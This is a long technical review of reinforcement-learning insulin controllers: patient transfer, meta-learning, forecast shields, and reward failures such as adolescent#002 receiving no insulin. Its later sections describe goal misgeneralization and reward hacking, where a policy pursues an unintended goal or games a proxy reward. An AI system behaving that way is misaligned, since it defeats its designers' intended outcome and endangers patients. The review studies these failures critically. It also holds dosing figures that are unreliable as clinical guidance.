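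To measure similarity, the researchers set each virtual patient's glucose to 100 mg/dL with no food or active insulin. They give one small dose, about 0.23 units for adults, 0.18 for adolescents and 0.09 for children, and measure how long glucose takes to rise to 120 with no further insulin. Their index is:

κ = (120 − 100) / (dose × time)

A low κ means glucose rises slowly, which they interpret as high sensitivity. All patients in a cohort receive the same dose, so the index ranks them only by time. That time also depends on how quickly each patient absorbs insulin and how fast the liver releases glucose. A single number cannot separate these effects from sensitivity.

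The resulting groups don't match insulin needs well. Child#008 is the only outlier among the children, although this child's TDI of 21.5 units is ordinary. Child#005 and child#007, who need about twice as much, are in the main group. One adult group contains adult#003, adult#004, adult#006 and adult#007, whose needs range from 33.8 to 61.4 units. Patients matched by this index can still need very different amounts of insulin, so copying doses directly from one to another would be risky.

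Basu and colleagues instead start the new patient with a forecasting model learned from the reference patient. They first train a policy on the reference patient and use it to generate 10,000 simulated runs. They then train a recurrent network on these runs to predict the next glucose reading from recent glucose, insulin and food. During the new patient's treatment, the program repeatedly uses this network to simulate the next 45 minutes under different doses, and trains the dosing policy on both real and synthetic steps. It also periodically updates the network with the patient's real data.

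Each step lasts nine minutes, so a simulated sequence has five steps. The return it contributes to training is:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + γ⁴·r₄ + γ⁵·(estimated value after the fifth step)

Forty-five minutes covers only the beginning of insulin's action. Accounting for the rest depends on the estimated value at the end, which is unreliable early in training. The simulated sequences also assume that the patient eats nothing more.

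A model from adult#003 clearly helped learning for adult#006, who is in the same group. It did little for adult#008, who is in a different group, but a model from adult#002, in adult#008's own group, helped. Keeping the copied model fixed worked worse than updating it. Copying the reference patient's policy directly gave the best early results, but policies trained on the new patient later did better. These results fit Fox and colleagues' experience, but three seeds and a few pairs of patients are weak evidence that κ is the right way to match patients.

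Basu and colleagues then compared the method with conventional controllers on one matched patient per cohort. They ended each run as soon as glucose left the range of 70 to 200 mg/dL.

| Average time before leaving 70–200 mg/dL | Basal-bolus | PID | Matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult#006 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Adolescent#010 | 3.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Child#010 | 2.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.8 hours |

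The matched method roughly doubled the time in each case. However, the basal-bolus treatment was at a disadvantage because it used the reference patient's settings. Even the best controller kept glucose in this range for less than seven hours on average. With the matched method, Adult#006 spent 52% of that time between 100 and 150 mg/dL, barely more than the 50% under the other two controllers, so the method's advantage was almost entirely that it avoided the limits for longer.

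### The 91% figure from real data

Basu and colleagues also report 91.31% accuracy for forecasts on patient 540, one of 12 real adults in the OhioT1DM dataset, which contains eight weeks of records from each. No learned policy chose this patient's doses, and they explain that recorded data can't show what would have happened under different doses.

A separate forecasting network, trained on adult#004, predicted patient 540's next reading, five minutes ahead. A forecast counted as correct if it fell in the same zone as the real reading: below 80, from 80 to 130, or above 130 mg/dL. Removing short fragments and readings outside 70 to 200 mg/dL left 1,911 samples.

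This test is easy because glucose usually moves only a few mg/dL in five minutes, so a forecast that repeated the current reading would also be correct most of the time. Basu and colleagues do not report how accurate that forecast would be, so it is hard to tell how much the network improved on it. They also excluded readings below 70 and above 200 mg/dL, where dosing errors matter most.

The network achieved this accuracy even though the researchers left the patient's insulin boluses out of the data. A five-minute forecast can therefore be accurate here with little or no information about how far a dose lowers glucose, whereas a dosing policy must account for that effect over hours. The result shows that a model of a virtual adult can follow one real person's short-term glucose trend, but it is not evidence that a controller trained with such a model would dose that person safely.

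### What each method takes from the new patient

The methods differ both in the length of time they need and in what happens to the patient during it.

| Method | Data from the new patient | Source of doses during collection |
|---|---|---|
| Milton and Lieck | None | No collection period |
| Zhu and colleagues | 30 days | Policy in training for basal insulin; calculator for meals |
| Fox and colleagues (RL-Trans) | 200 to 1,000 days, plus validation | Policy in training for all insulin |
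| Basu and colleagues | One fasting test, then continuing treatment | Policy in training for all insulin |
| Emerson and colleagues | About 100 to 208 days of records | PID control with some random variation; calculator for meals |

Thirty days under Zhu and colleagues' controller would be much safer than thirty days under RL-Trans. In one five-minute step, their controller can give at most ten minutes' worth of basal insulin, while RL-Trans can give up to 216 minutes' worth. A bad dose from Zhu and colleagues' controller does little harm unless it is repeated many times, and the rule at 80 mg/dL interrupts such a series. RL-Trans can give a full meal bolus in a single step when there is no meal. However, the tighter limit means that the patient has to announce every meal, and errors in counting carbohydrates can still be dangerous.

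Basu and colleagues' fasting test would place little burden on a patient, but the treatment that follows could be dangerous. Their method transfers the forecasting model but not the dosing policy, so a policy with almost no training chooses the early doses. Adult doses go up to 2.5 units every nine minutes. A policy that chose each of the eleven available doses equally often would give an adult about 200 units a day, three and a half times the median adult's needs. Training on synthetic data before the first real dose would reduce this danger, as would starting with the reference patient's policy, which did better early in their experiments.

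Emerson and colleagues use data recorded under a conventional controller, so the patient receives no doses from a partly trained policy. However, collecting the data takes longer than Zhu and colleagues' thirty days.

A population policy is used on a new patient without first collecting that patient's data, so nobody can discover beforehand that it suits the patient badly. If the patient resembles nobody in the training group, the first sign may be an episode of low glucose during ordinary treatment. A clinic could reduce that risk by starting with tight dose limits and relaxing them as readings accumulate, but this would cause more high glucose in the first weeks.

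## Meta-learning and adaptation while the controller runs

Glucose readings after each dose gradually show how a new patient responds to insulin. Adaptive controllers use those readings to change the policy, or to update a forecast that determines which of the policy's doses are allowed.

### What a longer record can reveal

Each response to a dose makes some values of θ, the patient's parameters, more plausible than others. Bayes' rule combines the evidence:

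P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × product over all steps of P(next reading | earlier readings and doses, θ)

P(θ) is how common such patients are in the population, which a controller can learn from its training patients.

A longer record can replace large test doses. For the two hypothetical patients with correction factors of 90 and 45 mg/dL per unit, the effects of a 0.1-unit dose differ by only 4.5 mg/dL. If noise in each measured fall has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, a single dose can barely distinguish the patients. The average of twenty independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.2 mg/dL, so the difference becomes detectable. In practice, telling the patients apart would take longer, because successive sensor errors are correlated and meals also affect glucose.

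None of the controllers below calculates this formula directly. A recurrent policy can approximate it with fixed weights, because the summary it carries from step to step depends on how the patient has responded so far. This is called in-context adaptation. Other controllers change the policy's weights or fit a separate forecasting model to the patient.

### Six days of data from a new patient

In *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted a policy to each new patient using about six days of data. They used the ten virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. Meta-SAC is their adapted soft actor-critic policy, and Meta-HyCPAP combines several such policies with model-predictive control.

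The policy is a recurrent network that receives past observations, doses and rewards. It sets the insulin rate between zero and ten times the patient's basal rate, so one five-minute step can deliver up to 50 minutes' worth of basal insulin, compared with 216 minutes' worth in Fox and colleagues' system.

The program first trains the policy on several patients, as in ordinary pooled training, and keeps their records in a shared memory. It differs from fine-tuning in how it reuses old data afterwards. Unlike some other meta-learning methods, it does not simulate adaptation during training or reward policies that adapt well.

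The trained policy then treats the new patient for about six days, which gives some 1,700 records at five-minute intervals, and the program fine-tunes the policy on them. Next, it trains a logistic classifier to tell the new patient's records from the old ones. The classifier's output gives each old record a weight β, which should be high if the record looks as though it could have come from the new patient. (Lv and colleagues describe the odds the other way round, which would favor the least similar records. This is probably a slip in the wording.)

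The program continues training on the weighted old records, with a penalty for moving far from the original network weights. With φ for the network weights, it maximizes:

average of β × (training objective) − ((1 − ESS)/2) × ‖φ − φ_train‖²

ESS is the normalized effective sample size, which measures how much of the old data is useful for the new patient. For m records:

ESS = (Σβ)² / (m × Σβ²)

Four records with weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have an ESS of 0.73, so the penalty's coefficient is 0.14. If one record has all the weight, ESS falls to 0.25 and the coefficient rises to 0.375.

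The penalty is therefore strongest for a patient whose records resemble few of the old ones. This makes sense statistically, because the policy could easily overfit the little relevant data available. But it also keeps the policy close to its starting point for the patients whom that starting point is likely to suit worst.

Lv and colleagues say that the training patients and the new patients did not overlap, but not how they divided the ten adults. Their results for model-predictive control are identical to those in the experiments that tested all ten adults, so they probably tested every adult as a new patient at some point and trained on others each time, though they don't describe doing this. Without the number of training patients, it is hard to tell how much variety among patients the policy was trained on.

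They also report no glucose results for the six days of data collection. In their written procedure, the learned policy chooses doses during those days without the protection of model-predictive control.

### Blending two doses

Meta-HyCPAP builds an ensemble of policies from one network by applying a fixed set of masks, each of which switches off different parts of the network. The resulting policies share some of their weights. Each policy outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over doses. The ensemble's mean dose, μ_RL, is the average of the policies' means. Its variance, σ²_RL, is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as the policies' mean doses get further apart.

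The other part is a model-predictive controller that tries to keep forecast glucose within a zone. Its dose is μ_MPC, with a variance σ²_MPC that the researchers set by experiment. The blended dose is:

μ = (μ_RL × σ²_MPC + μ_MPC × σ²_RL) / (σ²_MPC + σ²_RL)

Suppose the ensemble's average is 4 times the basal rate, the model-predictive control output is 2 times, and σ²_MPC is 1. If the ensemble's five policies have means of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, and individual variances of 0.2, the total variance is 0.22. The blend is then (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.22)/1.22, or about 3.6 times the basal rate. If the means were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 instead, the average would still be 4, but the total variance would be 5.4 and the blend would fall to about 2.3 times the basal rate.

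The policies may all agree on a wrong dose, because they trained on the same patients and share part of a network. A patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin can have ordinary readings until the first large dose. The ensemble might then agree on a dose that would suit the training patients but not this one, and the blend would follow it. Disagreement is therefore a better warning of unfamiliar readings than of an unfamiliar patient whose readings look ordinary.

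### A new patient and larger meals

The researchers tested each controller in 20 two-day runs per patient. The familiar schedule had meals of 45, 60 and 60 grams of carbohydrate, and a harder one had meals of 85, 100 and 100 grams, larger than any used in training. The table gives the results without meal announcements. It includes the policies that Lv and colleagues trained on each patient individually, so that readers can calculate the transfer loss.

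| Controller | TIR, familiar meals | Below 70, familiar meals | TIR, larger meals | Below 70, larger meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive control | 77.4% | 0.0% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| SAC, trained on the patient | 81.8% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 0.5% |
| HyCPAP, trained on the patient | 83.6% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SAC, new patient | 80.0% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 10.3% |
| Meta-HyCPAP, new patient | 81.4% | 0.0% | 59.1% | 0.1% |

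Meta-SAC lost only 1.8 points in transfer on familiar meals and still outperformed model-predictive control, which is a good result for six days of data. On larger meals it lost 8.8 points.

Larger meals are harder for any controller, and they lowered TIR under model-predictive control by 19.6 points. The policies trained on the patient lost only slightly more, 21.5 points. Neither a new patient nor larger meals alone therefore hurt performance much. If their effects had added up, Meta-SAC would have reached about 58.5% on larger meals, 7 points above its actual result.

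A likely reason is that an error in estimated sensitivity matters more when doses are larger. If a policy acts as though one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL when it really lowers it by 48, glucose falls 24 mg/dL further than expected after three units and 64 mg/dL further after eight. Six days of ordinary meals might never require a dose large enough to make the error obvious.

Glucose fell below 39 or rose above 400 mg/dL in 20% of Meta-SAC's runs on larger meals, and in none of the runs with the other controllers in the table. Meta-SAC's time below 70 mg/dL averaged 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points. Both results would fit a policy that failed completely in two of the ten adults and worked tolerably in the other eight, but Lv and colleagues do not report results for individual patients.

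The blend prevented this failure. The larger meals probably made the ensemble disagree, which moved the doses towards those of model-predictive control. The blend's advantage over model-predictive control shrank from 4.0 points of TIR on familiar meals to 1.3 on larger ones. When meals were announced, all three controllers tested on new patients had a TIR of about 80.5% to 80.8% on the larger meals.

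Meta-HyCPAP had no failures in 200 two-day runs, 20 for each of ten virtual adults. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5% per run. The adults also ate on schedule, and none of the tests included a child or an adolescent.

### Fitting a forecast to the patient

Kwon and colleagues leave the policy unchanged on unseen patients. They adapt a glucose forecast instead and use it to check the policy's doses. The forecast extends up to two hours ahead in 24 steps. It comes from a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that calculates how fast a hidden state is changing. A numerical solver uses that rate to move the state forward in time.

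The model contains K such networks, which turn the same recent history and proposed action into K basic forecasts of how glucose will change. The patient's forecast is a weighted sum of them. To choose the weights, the program takes stretches of the patient's record for which the outcome is known. It puts the basic forecasts for those stretches in a matrix G and the observed changes in a vector y, and solves:

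w* = argmin ‖G·w − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

This is regularized least squares, and it has a direct solution:

w* = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹·Gᵀ·y

The program can therefore fit a new patient in one calculation, with no further training of the networks.

In a simplified example, one basic forecast describes the effect of insulin and another the effect of food. For a dose without food, they predict glucose changes of −40 and 0 mg/dL, and the patient's glucose actually falls by 20. For the same dose with a meal, they predict −40 and +60, and glucose actually rises by 40. Ignoring the λ term, the weights that fit both results are 0.5 and 1.0, so the patient is half as sensitive to insulin as the basic forecast assumes and responds normally to food. For twice the dose with the same meal, the weighted forecast is a rise of 20 mg/dL, from 0.5 × (−80) + 1.0 × 60. The basic forecasts in the real model may not have such clear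 meanings.

The λ term keeps the weights small when the data is noisy or scarce. Because the model forecasts changes in glucose, weights near zero make it forecast almost no change when it has very little data. A cautious default might instead assume an average or a sensitive patient.

The fitted weights contain some information about the individual patient beyond age group and condition. Kwon and colleagues calculated 20 sets of weights for each of 90 virtual patients, 30 for each of three diabetes conditions. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two sets have the same proportions and 0 means that they are unrelated. On average, a set scored 0.88 against its own patient's mean and 0.07 against other patients' means. Matching each set to the nearest patient mean identified the right patient 32% of the time, compared with about 10% if the weights reflected only age group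 and condition.

This had little effect on the accuracy of the forecasts. For unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average absolute errors, apparently in mg/dL, were:

| Cohort | Fixed weights | Weights fitted to the patient | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 31.12 | 29.99 | 4% |
| Adolescents | 16.61 | 16.25 | 2% |
| Adults | 13.10 | 12.84 | 2% |

The unadapted model's fixed weights were averaged over test patients with the same condition, so they already contained some information about the group. Even so, with an error of 30 mg/dL in children, most of the problem remains unsolved.

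### A shield on the policy's doses

The shield combines these forecasts with fixed rules. Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends carbohydrate and blocks insulin. From 60 to 80, it makes no forecasts, because small errors near the limit had caused repeated, unnecessary recommendations to eat. At 80 and above, it pairs the few bolus sizes that the policy rates as most likely with every available meal size, and penalizes any combination with a forecast below 80 mg/dL or above an upper limit. A separate rule discourages all but the two smallest bolus settings while glucose is between 70 and 180.

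Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low glucose. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the patient's real glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, the real glucose stays at or above 70 for that period, also with probability at least 1 − α, because it is at most ε below the forecast.

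The shield's limit of 80 mg/dL corresponds to ε = 10. Kwon and colleagues set this margin at roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error on held-out days, which was 4.42 mg/dL. For unseen type 1 patients, though, the average absolute error was between 12.8 and 30.0 mg/dL. That average includes forecasts that were too low, which the theorem allows, so it does not strictly disprove the assumption. But if the forecaster overestimates glucose about as often as it underestimates it, real glucose must often fall more than 10 mg/dL below the forecast. A child's dose with a forecast minimum of 85 mg/dL would pass the check, and if that forecast were 30 mg/dL too high, the real minimum would be 55 mg/dL.

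The guarantee also does not ensure that the patient will stay safe, because it covers one decision over at most two hours, and insulin can act for longer. Each further decision adds another chance of error. The guarantee applies to actions the shield has checked and permitted, but in the experiments the shield only made dangerous actions less likely.

The size of that effect depends on the policy. A penalty of 5 multiplies an action's relative probability by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. If a policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% probability and a safe one 10%, the penalty reduces the dangerous dose's probability to about 6%. If the policy gives the dangerous dose 99.9%, its probability remains 87%. A penalty of 15, the largest in the main experiments, would reduce it to 0.03%. The shield checks only the policy's top few doses, and if it penalizes all of them, it can make the unchecked doses more likely.

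### Where the shield helps and where it fails

The shield raised TIR in unseen type 1 patients by 3.1 to 8.1 points for six of the eight algorithms, bringing it to between 82.6% and 86.5%. These gains recovered a substantial part of the roughly ten points that most policies had lost across all conditions. The shield had almost no effect on the other two algorithms, CUP (−0.2 points) and PCPO (−0.1).

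Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1 diabetes. This matches the average of the gains in their table when CUP and PCPO are excluded. The average of all eight gains is about 4.5. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the abstract are for type 2 diabetes, where CPO gained 13.5 points and PPO-Lag gained 14.2.

The researchers also tested a simpler shield that uses only current readings and active insulin. It suspends boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, recommends eating when it is below 70, and forces a correction when it is above 250 and there is little active insulin. The comparison below is for type 1 diabetes and comes from the appendix, whose averages differ slightly from those in the main text.

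| Algorithm | TIR: no shield | TIR: forecast | TIR: rules | Below 70: no shield | Below 70: forecast | Below 70: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 81.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 12.4% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| PPO-Lag | 78.7% | 85.8% | 73.2% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| CUP | 74.4% | 74.9% | 69.1% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 3.5% |
| PCPO | 34.6% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |

The rules led to less low glucose than the forecast shield did for all eight algorithms, including the four not shown here. However, they also increased high glucose, which rose from 2.0% to 14.2% of readings with PPO-Lag. The forecast shield gave a better balance and a lower risk index, but a clinician concerned mainly about severe lows might prefer the rules for some patients.

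The PCPO result shows that the forecast shield cannot repair a controller that started out poor, because it can only choose among doses to which the policy gives some probability. The CUP result is more troubling because CUP had the highest TIR of all eight algorithms on the training patients. Good performance on those patients therefore does not guarantee that the shield will help on unseen patients.

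In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, although TIR rose. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to recommendations to eat, since eating raises glucose suddenly. They also warn that unannounced meals could invalidate the forecasts. The forecaster normally receives the time and size of the next meal, so in its present form it could not protect a fully closed loop.

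It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from adapting to the patient. Fitted weights reduced the forecast error by only 2 to 4% in type 1 diabetes, and Kwon and colleagues did not test the shield with fixed weights. Much of the improvement may come from forecasting at all, the fixed limits on large doses, and the recommendations to eat.

### Margins learned from the patient's own forecast errors

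With a fixed margin of 10 mg/dL, a controller treats every patient's forecasts as equally reliable. TSODE, the controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025), instead adjusts the margin based on the size of recent forecast errors. It runs in simglucose and makes a decision every three minutes.

TSODE chooses a dose by Thompson sampling. For each combination of glucose level, trend and dose, it keeps a running estimate of the reward and of how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random value from each dose's estimate and picks the dose with the highest draw, so it continues to try doses whose estimates are still uncertain. In testing, it picks the dose with the highest estimated average reward.

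A neural differential equation then forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes under that dose. In a step called conformal calibration, the controller compares earlier forecasts with what happened and finds a margin that forecast errors rarely exceed. It subtracts this margin from the new forecast's weighted average, and the result must be at least 120 mg/dL. If a dose fails this test, the controller reduces it to the largest dose that passes, or to zero.

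A second test limits how fast glucose may fall. The printed formula adds the error allowance to the forecast slope when it should subtract it, so a less reliable forecast would pass more easily. This may be only a misprint. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, as it is after a large meal, when misjudging insulin sensitivity can do the most damage. Fixed limits on active insulin still apply.

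Liu and colleagues trained TSODE on adult#001 and adult#002 and tested it on adult#005.

| Controller on adult#005 | TIR | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 89.3% | 10.0% |
| TSODE, warmed up on adult#005 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| TSODE, trained on the other two adults | 88.9% | 3.8% |

Transferring the controller lowered TIR by 2.4 percentage points and roughly doubled low glucose. The transferred controller still matched PID control on TIR and left much less low glucose. Liu and colleagues make its advantage look larger by comparing its result with a PID score of 75.1%, which is the score for adult#001.

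Adult#005 is also an easy patient to test on. This adult needs more insulin than any of the other 29 patients, and TSODE's doses range from 0 to 3.0 units and are not scaled by basal rate. Doses learned on other adults are therefore more likely to be too small for adult#005 than too large. Adult#004, who needs about half as much insulin, would be a better test of safety. The meals came at the same times and in the same sizes every day, and the controller gave insulin in advance for scheduled or predicted food.

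*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, by Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), bases its forecasts entirely on data from the patient being treated. The program learns a forecasting model from the data that the policy generates during training and uses it to simulate candidate dose sequences. It rejects any sequence forecast to bring glucose below 54 mg/dL, and a separate safety controller takes over if none remains. Huang, Fu and colleagues object that the linear model in HyCPAP's model-predictive controller cannot capture all of the patient's glucose dynamics.

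The controller reached 72.5% TIR in adults, improving on its baseline by 2.54%. Learning the model from the patient avoids the mismatch between patients but provides little protection early on, when the model has hardly any data. The limit of 54 is also too low to leave room for forecast error, because 54 is already a severe low and a forecast of 55 would pass.

In all of these tests, the controller must identify a patient whose parameters then stay much the same. Six days of records would average over the changes in insulin sensitivity that a real person has within a day. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses changing conditions more directly. It introduces WISDOM, a meta-learning method for tasks that change at uncertain intervals, and includes an insulin pump among its benchmarks. It scores that task by average return over six random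 seeds, which does not distinguish a patient whose glucose was often slightly high from one who was briefly in danger.

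## When a reward works for some patients and not for others

The remedies so far change the policy and keep the reward. They rely on a higher reward meaning better treatment for every patient, which researchers can check only for the patients they test. Training maximizes a proxy reward, which designers choose partly because a program can calculate it at every step. The true reward is the outcome they want, such as a long life with few complications. When treatment goes badly in a new patient, the policy may be getting a low proxy reward, or a high proxy reward may no longer mean a good outcome. Training a better policy on the same reward helps only in the first case.

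### Telling a bad policy from a bad reward

If a policy trained on patient A treats patient B badly, it may have failed to control B's glucose, in which case both the proxy reward and the true reward fall. The proxy may also have stopped tracking the true reward in B, so that the policy still earns a high proxy reward while the true reward falls. Or the proxy may have been wrong from the start, and nobody noticed that the true reward was already low in A.

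| | Proxy in A | True reward in A | Proxy in B | True reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost control | High | High | Low | Low |
| Proxy breaks down in B | High | High | High | Low |
| Proxy wrong from the start | High | Low | High or low | Usually low |

"High" and "low" have to be defined relative to a reference policy on the same patient, such as a well-tuned PID controller, because some patients are hard to control with any policy.

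Glycemic risk and TIR can diverge in the way the middle row describes. If a policy held patient A at 139 mg/dL all day and patient B at 185, A would have a risk of zero and a TIR of 100%, while B would have a risk of 4.2 and a TIR of 0%. B's risk is better than the median of 6.50 that Fox and colleagues' patient-specific policies achieved, so a researcher who looked only at risk would see no problem. How serious the problem is depends on the choice of true reward, since TIR counts a reading of 185 as no better than one of 400.

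Published results rarely include all four measurements. In Kwon and colleagues' benchmark, TIR fell and risk rose together, which looks like a loss of control. Fox and colleagues report that borrowed policies did worse on the proxy, but their results don't establish how other outcomes changed.

Serafini and colleagues' study of weekly insulin limits contains two of the patterns. In adult#07, low glucose went far past the level that triggers the lowest reward, so the policy had lost control. Across all ten adults, much of the extra high glucose did not reduce the policy's reward, because it stayed under the reward's 20% threshold. The policy had trained on all ten, so the reward was already a wrong proxy during training.

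A more decisive test is to train a new policy on B with the same proxy reward, then measure both the proxy and true rewards it achieves. If both are high, the proxy suits B and the problem was the old policy. If the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low, the proxy doesn't suit B. If both are low, B may be hard to control or training may have failed. A policy from another source that does better on B would show that training failed.

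To show that a proxy was wrong from the start, the researcher also needs a policy trained directly on the true reward in patient A. Without it, a low true reward might only mean that A is hard to treat. A simulator allows this comparison whenever a program can calculate the true reward.

### Goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a policy stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Pursuing either goal earned the same reward in training, so training could not favor the intended one, but the two goals require different actions in the new environment.

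Goal misgeneralization resembles a proxy that breaks down in a new patient. Both problems are invisible in the training patient, and in both the policy is still doing something well. But when a proxy breaks down, the reward that the designers wrote stays high in patient B although B is doing badly. In goal misgeneralization, the written reward may be entirely correct, and it falls in B because the policy is achieving something else. Goal misgeneralization would therefore look like lost control in measurements of the two rewards.

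To tell those two apart, a researcher needs evidence of what the policy is steering towards. Suppose good control in patient A always coincided with about 50 units of insulin a day. Training might then produce a policy that keeps glucose in range, or one that keeps the daily total near 50, and both would earn about the same reward. The second policy would be dangerous for patient B, who needs 35 units. A researcher could test for it by withholding a dose while B's glucose is normal. If the policy later adds the missing insulin when B's glucose doesn't require it, the policy is probably steering towards the total. An error about B's insulin sensitivity would not by itself explain the added insulin.

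Such a policy is possible in principle, because the input usually includes past doses. The transfer experiments in simglucose measured only outcomes and didn't run a test like this one, so they don't establish that the losses were due to goal misgeneralization. An ordinary error about how strongly B responds to insulin is enough to explain them.

### Why adolescent#002 received no insulin

A reward that had worked for 29 simglucose patients showed a weakness with the remaining one. The weakness involves the penalty that Fox and colleagues added to stop policies from avoiding further losses by ending a run early. This penalty subtracts 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL.

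For 29 of the patients, the upper limit also has the useful side effect of penalizing a policy that never doses, because their glucose passes 1,000 mg/dL within ten days without insulin. Adolescent#002 is the exception and stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. The policies that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch on this patient reliably learned never to dose, which left glucose above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time on average.

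Adolescent#002 does not have a mild form of the disease. It has the second-highest TDI of the adolescents, but TDI is a poor guide to how high glucose rises without insulin. A real person with type 1 diabetes who stopped all insulin would probably develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within days. None of the simulator's thirteen state variables represents those acids, so the reward could not reflect this danger.

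The size of the penalty explains why training went wrong. By the correct risk formula, a constant glucose of 1,000 mg/dL has a risk of about 191 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total cost of staying there forever is:

191 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 19,100

Without insulin, Adolescent#002's glucose stays below 1,000, so the penalty for never dosing is smaller than the penalty for glucose that stays at 1,000 permanently. Good control, with an average risk of 6.5, gets a penalty of about 650. A single overdose that takes glucose below 10 gets a penalty of 100,000, more than five times the penalty for permanent glucose of 1,000.

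Discounting has a large effect on this comparison. Ten days at 1,000 mg/dL contain 2,880 steps and reduce the undiscounted return by about 550,000, more than five penalties. But with a discount factor of 0.99, most of the weight falls on the next several hours, and the penalty dominates. Fox and colleagues used validation data to choose the discount factor and the penalty together. The three patients they used for tuning all need insulin to stay below 1,000 mg/dL.

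Early in training, the policy doses at random, and some doses are large enough to cause fatally low blood glucose. The critic learns that dosing often leads to a loss of 100,000, while giving no insulin loses at most 19,100. The policy therefore moves its output into the negative half of its range, where every value means no insulin. Fox and colleagues report that the randomness in its choices then falls to zero. From that point, new data contains no doses, so nothing corrects the critic's low estimate of dosing's value.

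The safety checks did not catch the problem either. A policy that gives no insulin to adolescent#002 keeps validation glucose between 30 and 1,000 mg/dL, so it remained eligible for selection. Fox and colleagues then picked the version with the lowest risk, so the final result suggests that none of the 300 versions was both safe and adequate in its dosing. An untreated patient also has no catastrophic failures, because these count only extremely low glucose.

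That perfect record may also have made the penalty look more effective than it is. Fox and colleagues used six patients, including adolescent#002, to measure how much the penalty reduces catastrophic failures. They do not break the result down by patient, but adolescent#002 is among the most prone to such failures, so some of the improvement may have come from giving this patient no insulin.

### Was the reward or the exploration at fault?

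The reward ranks the outcomes correctly. The penalty is 650 for good control, up to 19,100 for no insulin and 100,000 for a fatal overdose, and few clinicians would object to that order. A program that found the best policy for this reward would treat adolescent#002 with insulin. On this view, the problem is exploration, because the program stopped trying doses before it had learned to give safe ones.

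But the reward also determines how many mistakes the program can make before it gives up on dosing. Let p be the chance that an attempt to dose ends at once in a fatal low, and suppose that the attempt otherwise leads to good control. Dosing then has a lower expected cost than never dosing only if:

(1 − p)·650 + p·100,000 < cost of never dosing

The largest acceptable p depends on the level at which glucose settles without insulin. Fox and colleagues do not report that level for adolescent#002, so the table uses three possible levels. Its last column uses the reward from their fine-tuning experiments, which has no penalty and adds 100 at every step.

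| Glucose without insulin | Risk | Cost of never dosing | Largest acceptable p, original reward | Largest acceptable p, fine-tuning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mg/dL | 56 | 5,600 | 5% | 53% |
| 600 mg/dL | 106 | 10,600 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 mg/dL | 191 | 19,100 | 19% | 100% |

If untreated glucose settled at 400, a 6% chance of a fatal low would make no treatment the better choice under the original reward. A policy that has just started to learn could easily exceed that risk. Under the fine-tuning reward, the policy could cause a fatal low in half of its attempts and dosing would still score better than no treatment. If untreated glucose settled at 600 or above, even certain death would score better under this reward than staying untreated, because the losses stop when the run ends. The original penalty was meant to remove that incentive.

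Fox and colleagues say that starting from a policy trained on another patient easily avoids the problem, because such a policy already gives roughly safe amounts of insulin. With this start, adolescent#002 spent 39.2% of the time above 180 mg/dL instead of 97%, though this is still well above the median of 26.6% for fine-tuned policies across all patients. The improvement shows that the patient is treatable, which rules out the explanation that no policy could do better.

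However, the fine-tuned policy had both a different starting point and a different reward, and the table suggests that the new reward alone could have made a difference. Two more training runs would separate the causes, one starting from scratch with the fine-tuning reward and the other starting from another patient's policy with the original reward. If only starting from another patient's policy helped, exploration would be the main problem, and if the new reward was enough on its own, the main problem would be the penalty.

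Until someone runs those experiments, the most reasonable interpretation is that the reward had the right optimum, but its scale made that optimum hard to reach in this patient. Under the retraining test, adolescent#002 is a case of failed training. The proxy discouraged the program from learning to lower glucose, but it did not score high glucose as good treatment. The limit of 1,000 mg/dL hid this problem in every other patient because leaving them untreated was penalized just as heavily.

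Reducing the upper glucose limit might fix this, if adolescent#002's glucose would rise above the new limit without insulin. In a simulator, a researcher can find such a limit by running each patient for ten days without insulin. Nobody could do that with a real person, so a clinical version would have to start from a policy that already gives insulin.

### Insulin cost as the proxy and as the true reward

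Maximizing a reward can also produce the wrong policy. Two studies of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward but does poorly on the true reward, use blood glucose control as a test case. The proxy and true rewards are reversed between the two studies.

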